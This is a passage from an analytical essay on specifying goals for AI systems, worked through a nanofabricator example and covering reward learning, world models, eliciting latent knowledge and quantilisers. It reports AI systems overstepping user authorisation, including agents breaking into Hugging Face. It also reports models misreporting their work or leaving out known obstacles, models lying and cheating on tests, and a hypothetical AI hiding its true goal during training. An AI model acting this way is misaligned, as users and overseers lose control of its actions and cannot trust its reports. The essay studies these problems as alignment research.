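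Σ log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y after instruction x, and the sum runs over the whole collection. The same parameters handle every instruction, so the model tends to learn a general habit of doing what the instruction describes. If it has learned to summarise reports and to translate letters into French, it can usually summarise a letter in French, even if no training example combined the two.

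Reinforcement learning often follows, with a reward model that predicts people's choices between responses. If r is the predicted reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model π₀, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose good responses earn 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of a good response then rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If the base model gives a good response 0.1 per cent of the time, the trained model does so about 96 per cent of the time. But if the base model's chance is 2^−40, as in the design with forty choices, it rises only to about one in 50 million.

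An instruction mainly replaces the definition of success, one of the four things that examples supply. The developer can write that products must be at least a millimetre across and that no more than one atom in a million may be out of place. The model can fill in much of the rest from ordinary usage and request clarification when something remains unclear. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a tool that lets the model send the user a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer. A fixed reward function doesn't give the developer this chance to clear up ambiguities.

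The model can also supply some unwritten constraints, since its training data covers poisons, laboratory accidents and customer complaints. It is less likely to supply constraints that people would think of only after seeing a nanofabricator. A clear request may make the first attempt better, but it can't show how to improve after a failure or whether the finished machine works.

### Understanding a goal and acting on it

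Before language models, many writers on AI risk illustrated the problem by describing systems that took requests literally. In one essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, without saying that she should arrive alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

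Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should have changed some minds at MIRI, because it usually did what people meant. He expected MIRI's researchers to reply that they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand people, only that it would care. Barnett agreed that they had always considered getting an AI to care a separate difficulty, but he thought the reply left out a third thing between understanding and caring.

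| | For a nanofabricator | How people could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The model has a good idea of what people would accept as a safe, working machine | With difficulty, since it might stay silent or lie |
| Specification | People can describe any outcome to the model and get a sound verdict on it | By comparing its verdicts with their own |
| Motivation | The system uses that idea to decide what to do | By watching what it does, including when it believes nobody is checking |

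Barnett's claim concerns the middle row. He argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and that later models could serve as a function that gives the value of any outcome, so developers would not have to write one by hand. He did not claim that a system would then be motivated by the function's output.

The historical part of Barnett's argument is fairly convincing. He quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger as saying that neither Bensinger nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to understand language so well so early. Barnett also found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky approved of the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Someone who believed that would hardly have counted on using a language model to specify goals.

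To judge a design for a nanofabricator, however, someone has to know what the machine would do and whether people would want that. Barnett's function covers only the second question. The model can probably answer it, and will reject a description that includes a leak of poisonous gas. But a set of drawings doesn't show whether the machine would leak, and no text records how such a machine behaves. The developer still needs simulations and experiments to find out. A search for designs that the model approves of can also exploit the model's mistakes, as with any surrogate.

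Barnett's critics focused on motivation. A defender of MIRI's view imagined developers who train an AI to fill the universe with diamond. The AI instead comes to want to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds will help it do so, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds. It then behaves just as they hope, so training gives it no reason to change. The defender added that an AI with half the abilities it needs tends to acquire the rest, but that nothing similar pushes an AI with half of people's values to acquire the others.

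Another participant answered that training itself provides the push. If a model learns never to lie, for example, it will lose reward in the rare cases where people think a lie is right, so the feedback becomes more detailed as the model improves. This seems right for behaviour that developers can test, such as honesty or stopping when told, because they can write thousands of cases. But they can't yet write realistic cases about running a nanofabricator, so the model would have to rely on habits learned in other work, where several different goals may fit the same good behaviour.

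There is some reason to expect that a model that understands a goal stated in words would also pursue it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But today's models need to understand such concepts early in training, and the essay argues that this makes the concepts more likely to shape what the models later pursue. The argument is plausible but probabilistic, and it applies best to systems that learn mostly from human text.

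### What imitation contributes

*Foom & Doom 2* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) argues that today's models are helpful because they imitate people, and bases this claim on how pretraining works. When a model sees in pretraining that the next letter of a text is "a", it directly learns to produce "a" there. People don't learn this way. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they want some.

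During pretraining, a language model picks up people's habits along with their knowledge, including the habit of taking a request in its ordinary sense. Judging by Byrnes's rough odds for a difficult proof, pretraining also supplies nearly all of the model's competence. He contrasts this with a future kind of AI that would work more like a brain and learn its goals entirely from rewards. Such a system could understand people very well and still use that understanding only as a set of useful facts.

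His argument also applies in part to language models as developers add more reinforcement learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of a pretrained model's behaviour is decent and would stay decent, 6 per cent is decent only until betrayal would benefit the model, and 34 per cent is rude or incoherent. Human ratings can remove the last group, but the first two look the same to raters, so their ratio stays at ten to one, or about 91 per cent to 9 per cent. If developers then reward the model for passing automatic tests by any means, cheating may become more common.

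Byrnes's evidence for this last step is thin, mainly reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones. He accepts that better tests would reduce the problem, though he doesn't know whether they could remove it.

Supporters of language models reply that when developers push a model too hard towards a learned reward, it usually starts repeating a word such as "bean", which is useless but harmless. Byrnes answers that this happens because present reinforcement learning is weak. Nobody has yet built a method that can produce long, original plans that work the first time, but he argues that a method strong enough to do so would also make the system competent at pursuing a badly chosen reward.

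### A business that nobody has started

In an online discussion about training methods, Byrnes illustrated the limits of imitation with an AI that has to think of a new kind of business, found the company and bring its revenue to a billion dollars a year without human help. If nobody has tried the idea, no training text can show how to carry it out.

His opponent suggested using a record of everything a successful founder thought, said and wrote over several years. Developers could reward the system at points where the company raised money or a new employee turned out well, or they could add the record to the training text with notes on the founder's mistakes. Byrnes replied that no such record can exist, because people have too many thoughts to write down and most of those thoughts aren't in English. He added that Jeff Bezos didn't need one to build Amazon, the first company he founded.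 In Byrnes's account, Bezos's brain had spent a lifetime marking ideas as promising or unpromising, and an AI that learned this way would have far too many thoughts for people to rate by hand.

The opponent agreed that the records were impractical, but pointed out that reinforcement learning would need an accurate simulation of a new company with its staff, customers and competitors, which would be just as hard to obtain. The opponent expected developers to build an assistant for chief executives first and learn from its use, or to train a system on easier tasks until its skill carried over.

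Much of the work in this example is less new than the business itself. People have written at length about hiring, contracts, prices and advertising, and a model can imitate all of it. It can't copy the judgement that this untried idea is better than a hundred others, but it could test the idea with a small trial and see within weeks whether anyone buys the product.

Byrnes's second example was a form of chess he invented, in which rooks and bishops can move at most four squares. He claimed that a computer could become very good at it only through reinforcement learning or something equivalent. Another participant proposed taking a chess program from before 2017, editing its rules, and lowering the value of a rook from 5 pawns to about 3.5 and of a bishop from 3 to about 2.5. The program's method of searching through possible moves would work as before. Byrnes conceded that this was probably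 right.

So an AI can do a new task without examples if someone can state the rules exactly and an existing method works under them. GPT-6 Astra has also settled mathematical problems that nobody had solved, so it had no solutions to copy, although it could imitate how mathematicians reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The results do refute the simple claim that a model trained on human text can't do anything that no human has done.

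A nanofabricator is harder than either case. People already do many of the tasks involved, such as planning an experiment or finding an error in a simulation, and a model can do them as a good chemist would. But nobody has organised error correction in a machine that places trillions of atoms. The laws of physics are known, like the rules of chess, but no program can search through their consequences for a whole machine. A prototype may also take months to fail, compared with days for a poor advertisement.

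The developer would have to rely on learning from results at those steps, probably with a great deal of reinforcement learning. If Byrnes is right, this would weaken the model's ordinary good conduct just where people find its work hardest to judge. The developer can limit the damage by asking for one stage at a time and keeping each request close to work people have already done, much as Pope proposed for the strawberry, though this would be slower than asking for the machine outright.

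### GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026 developers were testing whether models kept to their instructions when a task became difficult. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond what the user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in its public version, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI reported these figures itself at a product launch, but such a large difference suggests that training can greatly improve this behaviour.

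The improvement did not last. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult work without help, but sometimes continued without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization".

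Jain described a trade-off in how a model handles obstacles. A model that stops at every obstacle is useless for long projects, while one that always works around them may do so in a way the user would have forbidden. A nanofabricator project would consist largely of obstacles, so a model would face this trade-off constantly.

The episode is good evidence that understanding language isn't enough to make a model follow instructions reliably. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than the model before it and wrote better, yet it was worse at staying within limits. The episode is weaker evidence for Byrnes's theory. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause, so nobody outside the company can say whether reinforcement learning was responsible. The model may have misjudged what users would allow, or it may have identified the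 limits correctly and exceeded them anyway. Neither would show that it had a hidden goal. The incident that led OpenAI to pause training that month was separate and involved another model.

OpenAI was able to catch the fault before release because the tests used tasks whose proper limits people already understood. Similar tests for a nanofabricator would have to cover situations that nobody has faced. Even if a model stays within its limits in all of 100 trials, its true rate of overstepping could be as high as 3 per cent. In a project with 100 comparable obstacles, a model with that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of overstepping at least once.

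OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model's documents follow the user's directions more closely. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In a nanofabricator project, for example, it might fail to mention a bearing that it knew would jam. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

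A written goal therefore has to say what the system may do as well as what it should produce. The prompting advice that Search Engine Journal describes is for users to spell out the finished result and the decisions they want to make themselves. Under this advice, the model may make reasonable assumptions if it can reverse them later, but should check before doing anything irreversible. In office work, it is usually clear which actions are irreversible. With unfamiliar chemistry, the user may not know, and the model would have to predict it.

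## Defining the goal inside a model of the world, and limiting how far it is pursued

To predict which of its actions would be irreversible, a system needs a world model, an internal model of its surroundings that predicts the results of actions. If developers could read that model, they could also write the goal in it. They would state a condition on the model's variables, such as the positions of atoms, and a planner would search for actions that the model predicts will meet it. In symbols, the planner looks for actions a that maximise

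P(G | do(a)),

where G is the condition and do(a) means that the planner sets the actions itself.

Chess programs have pursued a goal defined inside a world model for decades. The rules are a complete world model, the goal is checkmate, and a program can search for it without having seen a won game. In principle, a developer could specify a nanofabricator the same way without reward data, because the model would predict the results of attempts that nobody has made.

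### Replacing part of the world with a program

In 2024 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong described one way to write such a condition, in a question headed *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach?* The example is a fusion power plant. The proposal assumes a world model whose variables each describe one place and correspond to things people care about, which the contributor admits is a big assumption. The method then has four steps:

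1. Draw a boundary around a site that includes some of the equipment the AI controls.
2. Write a program for the wanted behaviour. The fusion program takes in water and produces helium and electricity.
3. In a copy of the world model, cut out everything inside the boundary and put the program there instead.
4. Search for actions that make the site in the original model behave like the program in the copy.

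The boundary has to be what statisticians call a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside:

P(inside | boundary, outside) = P(inside | boundary).

For a power plant, this means that someone who knows everything that crosses the fence can learn nothing more about the plant by studying the town. The cut in step 3 comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. The cut replaces the mechanism behind some variables and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

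One way to write step 4 is as a search for the actions a that minimise

D(M(a), W),

where M(a) is what the model predicts will cross the boundary, W is what the program sends across it, and D measures the difference. If the program sends out 1,000 megawatts and the planned site would send out only 900, the planner keeps looking for better actions. The developer never has to explain how fusion works or show the planner a finished plant.

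### A battery and a leaking balloon

One reply to the proposal asked why the AI would build a fusion reactor when a battery and a leaking balloon would also produce electricity and helium. A longer test would make this particular trick impractical. A battery that stores 1,000 megawatt-hours can imitate a 1,000-megawatt plant for an hour, but imitating one for thirty years would take about 263,000 such batteries.

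The same reply raised a harder problem. The program places no limit on outputs that nobody listed. A real reactor might leak radiation, for example. The developer can add a limit on radiation, but then has to think of poisonous chemicals, waste heat and electromagnetic interference as well. Forbidding everything except helium and electricity would not work, because every real power plant gives off heat and so none would match the program. The planner has to tolerate some mismatch, and someone has to decide how much each kind matters. By then the developer is doing much the same work as someone who writes a reward function by hand.

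For a nanofabricator, the program would take in simple molecules, electricity and a file describing a product, and return the product. The counterpart of the battery and balloon is a cupboard of ready-made objects. The developer can rule this out by choosing the orders at random after the planner has finished the machine. If each order specifies 100 independent yes-or-no features, there are about 10^30 possible products, and a cupboard holding a billion of them would almost certainly not contain the right one.

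Unlisted outputs are a problem here too. They could include reactive molecules, dust from half-finished products or a copy of the machine. In the fusion discussion, one participant pointed out that self-replicating machines would be very useful for building a reactor, and that an AI with this goal would have no reason to keep one from escaping.

Still, unlike a reward based on microscope images, a condition on a world model can refer to atoms too deep inside a solid part for any microscope to image, so a convincing image is not enough to meet it. But to write that condition, developers have to know which of the model's variables represent the atoms.

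### Finding the right variables

Finding the atoms is easy in a hand-written simulator because the programmers named the variables, but a world model that a network learns from data consists of many unlabelled numbers. Two networks may represent the same facts quite differently, so finding the atoms in one model may not help with the next.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment, uses the term "pointers problem" for the general difficulty of pointing an AI at the highly abstract things people care about. "A carbon atom at this position" is fairly concrete, "a working nanofabricator" is more abstract, and "a machine that people would be glad to have" is more abstract still.

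A learned model may not contain the variables at all. Many recent systems compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next list instead of the next image. Such a model could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same list, so designers add a term to the training formula to prevent this. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, report that even with this protection, the latent state can fail to capture the physical situation properly, particularly where things change quickly. They call this fault physical representation laziness. A goal defined on such a state might have little to do with the objects it was supposed to describe.

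Describing the goal to the model in words can cause a different fault. Wang, Wei and Ling (2026), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, studied models that receive an instruction such as "put the red block left of the blue block". They identify instruction leakage as a problem and address it by keeping the goal out of the part of the model that predicts how things move. That principle seems right for a nanofabricator too. A model that uses the request when it predicts an experiment's result may forecast success simply because someone asked for it.

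Good short-term predictions don't show that a model has the right variables. The newsletter *TECH-EXTRA* warns that a model can predict the next video frame very well and still steer its user into a wall ten steps later. It advises buyers to ask how accurate a model remains over a long run, in conditions as different from its training as their own. Long-run accuracy would matter for building a nanofabricator, because the plan would have many thousands of steps.

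*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that being able to read and edit an AI's world model would be sufficient for robust alignment, even if the AI's plans and values stayed opaque. Researchers could inspect the AI's knowledge, add or remove concepts, and run simulations in its model. One option is to discard the AI systems that helped build the model and construct a new planner whose only information about the world comes from the readable model.

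*Research Agenda* proposes building what it calls standalone world models, without an agent. The aim is a powerful, well-structured model that people can interpret and consult for knowledge, though the paper describes many details of the plan as likely to change. A developer could use such a model to test designs for a nanofabricator, but people or an ordinary search program would have to come up with the designs.

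### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers could train a second network to answer questions about the variables instead of reading them directly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, described the difficulty with this in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. An AI that predicts the theft in detail has the information that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted video still shows it.

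The second network, called the reporter, receives the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on cases where they know the answer, but two different kinds of reporter give the right answer in all of those cases. One is a direct translator, which reports what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond, and the other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two disagree only when the video misleads people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

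This is the same ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues described for rewards, but in the world model. Developers could train a reporter for a nanofabricator on thousands of questions about surface atoms, because they can check the answers with a microscope. When someone asked about the inside of a bearing, the reporter might then give the answer that a chemist would believe after reading the technical report. A known example of a faulty bearing with a convincing report would distinguish this reporter from one that answers truthfully, but developers would have few such examples for a machine that has never existed.

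ARC's researchers look for a training method that works even in the worst case. They propose a method, try to imagine any way it could produce a human simulator, and reject it if they find one. They found such a counterexample to every method in the 2021 report. A method that fails this test might still work in practice, but a developer who can't check the answers would have trouble finding out whether it worked.

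ARC also held a contest for ideas. One entrant suggested that the AI keep every plausible reading of the goal, instead of trying to decide which one people meant, and score a plan by the reading under which it does worst. The table applies this to a part that the AI has to build.

| Plan | Score if the goal is a good image | Score if the goal is correct atoms | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the part carefully | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
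| Fake the image | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build it carefully and also fake the image | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rule rejects plain fakery without anyone having to say which reading is right, but the entrant acknowledged that it has weaknesses. With many possible readings, every plan will score badly under at least one, so the lowest score may be close to zero for all of them. A softer rule that gives some weight to the higher score avoids this, but it ranks the third plan above the first. The system also gains whenever it eliminates a reading that is hard to satisfy, so it has a reason to argue people out of their stricter demands. And the correct reading may not be among the candidates, especially if people made systematic mistakes in the training data.

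### When the model changes

Researchers at MIRI have long studied these questions using a deliberately simple goal. The diamond-maximiser problem is to work out how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as it can, even given unlimited computing power. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The task avoids disputes about human values, and an AI that maximised some other physical structure would not count as a solution.

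Suppose the developers write the definition in a simple model of chemistry, where carbon is the atom with a mass of 12 units. The AI later learns that about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon has a mass of 13. In an ordinary diamond, about one atom in twenty either is this heavier carbon or has it among its four neighbours, so the written goal would not count that atom. The AI might go to great trouble to remove the heavier carbon, even though nobody wanted it to.

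A deeper change to the model could leave the definition with nothing to refer to. If the new model describes matter as fields and has no variable for "atom", every plan may score zero. The planner then can't use the score to choose between plans, just as a policy can't learn from reward when all its attempts fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this an ontological crisis. It also lists the related problem of using several models of the same world at different levels of detail and moving sensibly between them.

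"Atoms in specified positions" has the same weakness. A drawing shows each atom as a point, but atoms in a real diamond constantly move by a few picometres, and quantum mechanics gives each one a spread of possible positions. A strict reading would therefore reject every product the machine made. The developer could require the average position to be within, say, 50 picometres of the plan, but would have to foresee the problem first.

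Keeping the original model fixed would prevent such surprises. A critic of the boundary proposal objected that any AI intelligent enough to be worth having would form its own world model anyway, and that an AI unable to do so would be little more useful than whatever had produced the first model. This argument goes too far, since chess programs have found brilliant moves under fixed rules. But it is stronger for a nanofabricator, because early laboratory results would almost certainly show that the first model was wrong in places. Developers would have to update the model and, after each update, check that the goal still referred to the same things. That is feasible if updates are rare and people can read both versions.

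### Getting the planner to pursue the condition

A correct condition in a stable model has no effect unless the planner acts on it. Programmers write an ordinary chess program's search themselves and make it play the move that the search ranks highest, so the program doesn't have to be trained to pursue checkmate.

For a task as large as building a nanofabricator, developers would probably train a network to do much of the planning, because a search through every possible action would never finish. The network might learn a different goal that fitted its training tasks, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Developers can reduce this risk by having the network only suggest plans, like the untrusted AI in the search programs described earlier, and having a program they wrote do the final check of those plans against the condition. But the network would still determine which plans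 the program considered, and it could consistently leave out the safer ones.

Participants in a discussion of the diamond problem disagreed about whether any known method would work. One observed that nobody had demonstrated a real-world system that robustly maximised any fixed goal, even an arbitrary one. An engineer asked why anyone would give an AI such a sweeping goal, and suggested asking it instead to lay out a diamond factory, then to order the equipment, then to clean machine A53. A separate program would block any task unlike those the AI had trained on.

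A defender of MIRI's view agreed that a sane developer would do just that. In this account, the purpose of solving the diamond problem was to show that researchers understood how to aim an AI at something, not to build a diamond maximiser, and that understanding would also help them build limited systems. This makes the problem less relevant to a practical developer than it first appears, but the engineer's approach needs a factory that people already know how to divide into tasks, and nobody has such a plan for a nanofabricator.

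*Embedded Agency* adds that an AI may create a rival when it hands part of its work to another system. For example, a program it sets up only to make money might propose plans that earn money by wrecking everything else. In a nanofabricator project, a program that cared only about the supply of reactive molecules could cause similar trouble. An AI can even create a rival by accident, because a search over a rich enough set of programs may turn up one that pursues aims of its own.

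The other complication arises when an AI's world model includes the AI itself. Suppose it can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and already knows that it will take the five. The probability that it takes the ten is then zero, so the formula for the expected result of taking the ten divides by zero. Some agents that use logical proof even reason their way to taking the five. The planner can avoid this problem by using do(a), which treats its action as if someone had set it from outside, as long as the planner's computer lies outside the system it models. That condition is harder to meet when the planner can modify its own equipment.

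### Adding a formal specification and a proof

David Dalrymple and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has a world model, a mathematical specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification within the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency created a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop tools for this approach.

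The proof might show that a plan has at most a probability ε of causing an unacceptable outcome, for instance a release of poison beyond the boundary. That holds only if the model is accurate enough. If δ is the probability that it is not, then

P(unacceptable outcome) ≤ ε + δ.

With an ε of one in a billion and a δ of 1 per cent, the guarantee for the real world is slightly worse than 1 per cent. A better model would improve it much more than a better proof. The framework therefore allows the model to include uncertainty, for example by covering a range of possible reaction rates. The plan must then be safe across the entire range, and for unfamiliar chemistry the range may be so wide that no plan qualifies.

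Writing the specification is also hard. In *the hard core of alignment is robustifying rl*, an online exchange about training methods, one participant challenged another to write a formula for their favourite human. The other replied that language models already have compact ways to refer to such things, and that developers have to use machine learning wherever mathematics falls short. The first worried that reinforcement learning may shift the meanings of the model's words toward whatever earns more reward. A specification for a nanofabricator can avoid some of this problem by limiting measurable quantities, such as the concentration of each known poison at the fence, but those limits don't protect against unknown poisons.

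In this framework, proof-finding is further along than world modelling. By October 2026, OpenAI's models had written Lean proofs for a large share of the hundreds of results the company released, so finding a proof looks much less daunting than it did in 2024. According to *TECH-EXTRA*, companies can buy world models that generate training data for robots, but not yet one that they could trust to reason about a physical plant and act on it over long periods. For a first nanofabricator, formal proof will probably be useful first in small, well-understood parts of the project, such as showing that a robot arm can't reach outside its enclosure.

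### Goals with a fence and a deadline

The boundary proposal also limits what the AI tries to affect. A planner that counts only what happens inside a warehouse before the end of the year gains nothing by taking over the electricity grid for its own sake, or by preventing people from switching the planner off in January.

The same limits can make the AI careless. A critic in the fusion discussion pointed out that an AI that models only the warehouse won't avoid a radiation leak that kills people outside, because its plan doesn't account for them. A deadline leaves a similar gap, because if sealed drums of waste start to leak in February, the leak falls outside the period that counts. Developers therefore need the planner to predict effects well beyond the area and period in which it pursues its goal, and to reject plans that would change anything important there.

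Another participant suggested giving the AI smaller tasks, such as designing one subsystem from a given set of parts. People and other AI systems would check each result, and occasional deliberate faults would keep the checkers alert, as digital images of guns do for airport screeners. The critic replied with examples of an AI that moves a box across a room by setting off explosives and another that frees a stuck bolt by levering against a vacuum chamber, which then leaks. The critic argued that an AI's supervisor has to rule out every senseless plan, not just find one sensible plan as someone doing the job would.

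The defender of small tasks replied that a robot that learned mainly by imitating people would not use explosives to move a box, because people don't. The critic agreed that imitation adds a fair amount of safety, but said the system would be only about as capable as the people it imitated.

The main objection to bounded goals appears in *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach?* A respondent there accepts that people can build AI safely if they restrict it in time and space and check its plans before using them, but says they will have strong reasons to use AI on long, complicated tasks that move too fast for anyone to check. The respondent also grants that a bounded AI might deliver the fusion plant, but doubts that this would do much to protect the world from other, less careful projects. That doubt doesn't matter to a developer who wants only the plant.

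A tight boundary could make it impossible to build a nanofabricator, however, because the work would involve suppliers, outside laboratories and many rounds of testing. Once the machine is finished, its products leave the warehouse, and limits on how the AI builds it don't restrict what somebody later makes with it.

### Quantilisers

A planner that maximises a score will choose the highest-scoring action, even if that action ranks first only because of an error in the model. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a milder rule called a quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution π₀ over actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a trained engineer might take. The quantiliser ranks these actions by predicted score, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability in π₀, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their probability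 under π₀.

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the highest score would wreck the laboratory. A maximiser always chooses that plan. A quantiliser with q = 1 per cent chooses at random among the ten highest-scoring plans, so it wrecks the laboratory 10 per cent of the time. An engineer who picked at random from all 1,000 would wreck it 0.1 per cent of the time.

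The rule never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π₀. If c(y) is the cost of action y, and no cost is negative, it follows that

Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y) c(y).

The expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI behaved like the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly or what the costs are, which makes it especially useful to a developer who can't list all the ways a new machine might do harm. It is the same inequality that earlier limited the damage from errors in a learned reward, with 1/q as a cap on the ratio C.

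The cap also limits the chance of success. If the base distribution succeeds with probability p, the quantiliser succeeds with probability at most p/q, and it reaches that limit only if the score ranks successful actions first. For an even chance of success, q can be no larger than 2p. The table shows the resulting cost bound. Its last two columns are for a developer who wants the bound to guarantee at most a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

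| Base success probability | Largest q for an even chance | Multiplier on cost, 1/q | Highest acceptable base rate of disaster | Safe trials needed to confirm that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 5 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 1.5% | 3% | 34 | 0.03% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| One in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 in 50 million | 150 million |
| 2^−40 | 2^−39 | 5.5 × 10^11 | 1 in 55 trillion | 165 trillion |

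The last row is the machine with forty choices and a base policy that gets each one right half the time. Even if that policy caused a disaster only once in a billion attempts, the bound on the probability of disaster would be 550, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound describes the worst case, in which the disastrous plans also score highest. If disasters were unrelated to the score, their rate would stay at one in a billion. But a developer who searches this hard in an imperfect model has good reason to expect a connection, because the search tends to select plans that exploit the model's errors.

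Such a quantiliser would be impractical to run anyway. The obvious method, drawing many actions from the base distribution and choosing among the best, takes at least 550 billion samples when q is 2^−39. A surrogate that scores a million designs a day would need about 1,500 years to score them.

Quantilisers therefore help little with a task that the base distribution almost never completes, which is the usual situation when nobody has an example. They become useful once something else has raised the base rate. If a curriculum or better chemistry made the policy 90 per cent reliable on each choice, its chance of getting all forty right would be about 1.5 per cent. The multiplier would fall from 550 billion to 34, and the developer could confirm a low enough rate of disaster with about 10,000 safe trials. Those trials would have to use the improved policy, because training may have made it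 less safe than the engineers it first imitated.

A developer could also apply the rule to one choice at a time. With q at one half and a reliable score for each of the forty choices, the policy that is right half the time would get them all right. If the base policy makes its choices independently, a fault that depends on a single choice becomes at most twice as likely, and one that needs two particular choices together becomes at most four times as likely. A fault that needs all forty can become about a trillion times as likely. The method therefore protects well against a single dangerous part, but very little against a danger that arises only when the whole machine is assembled.
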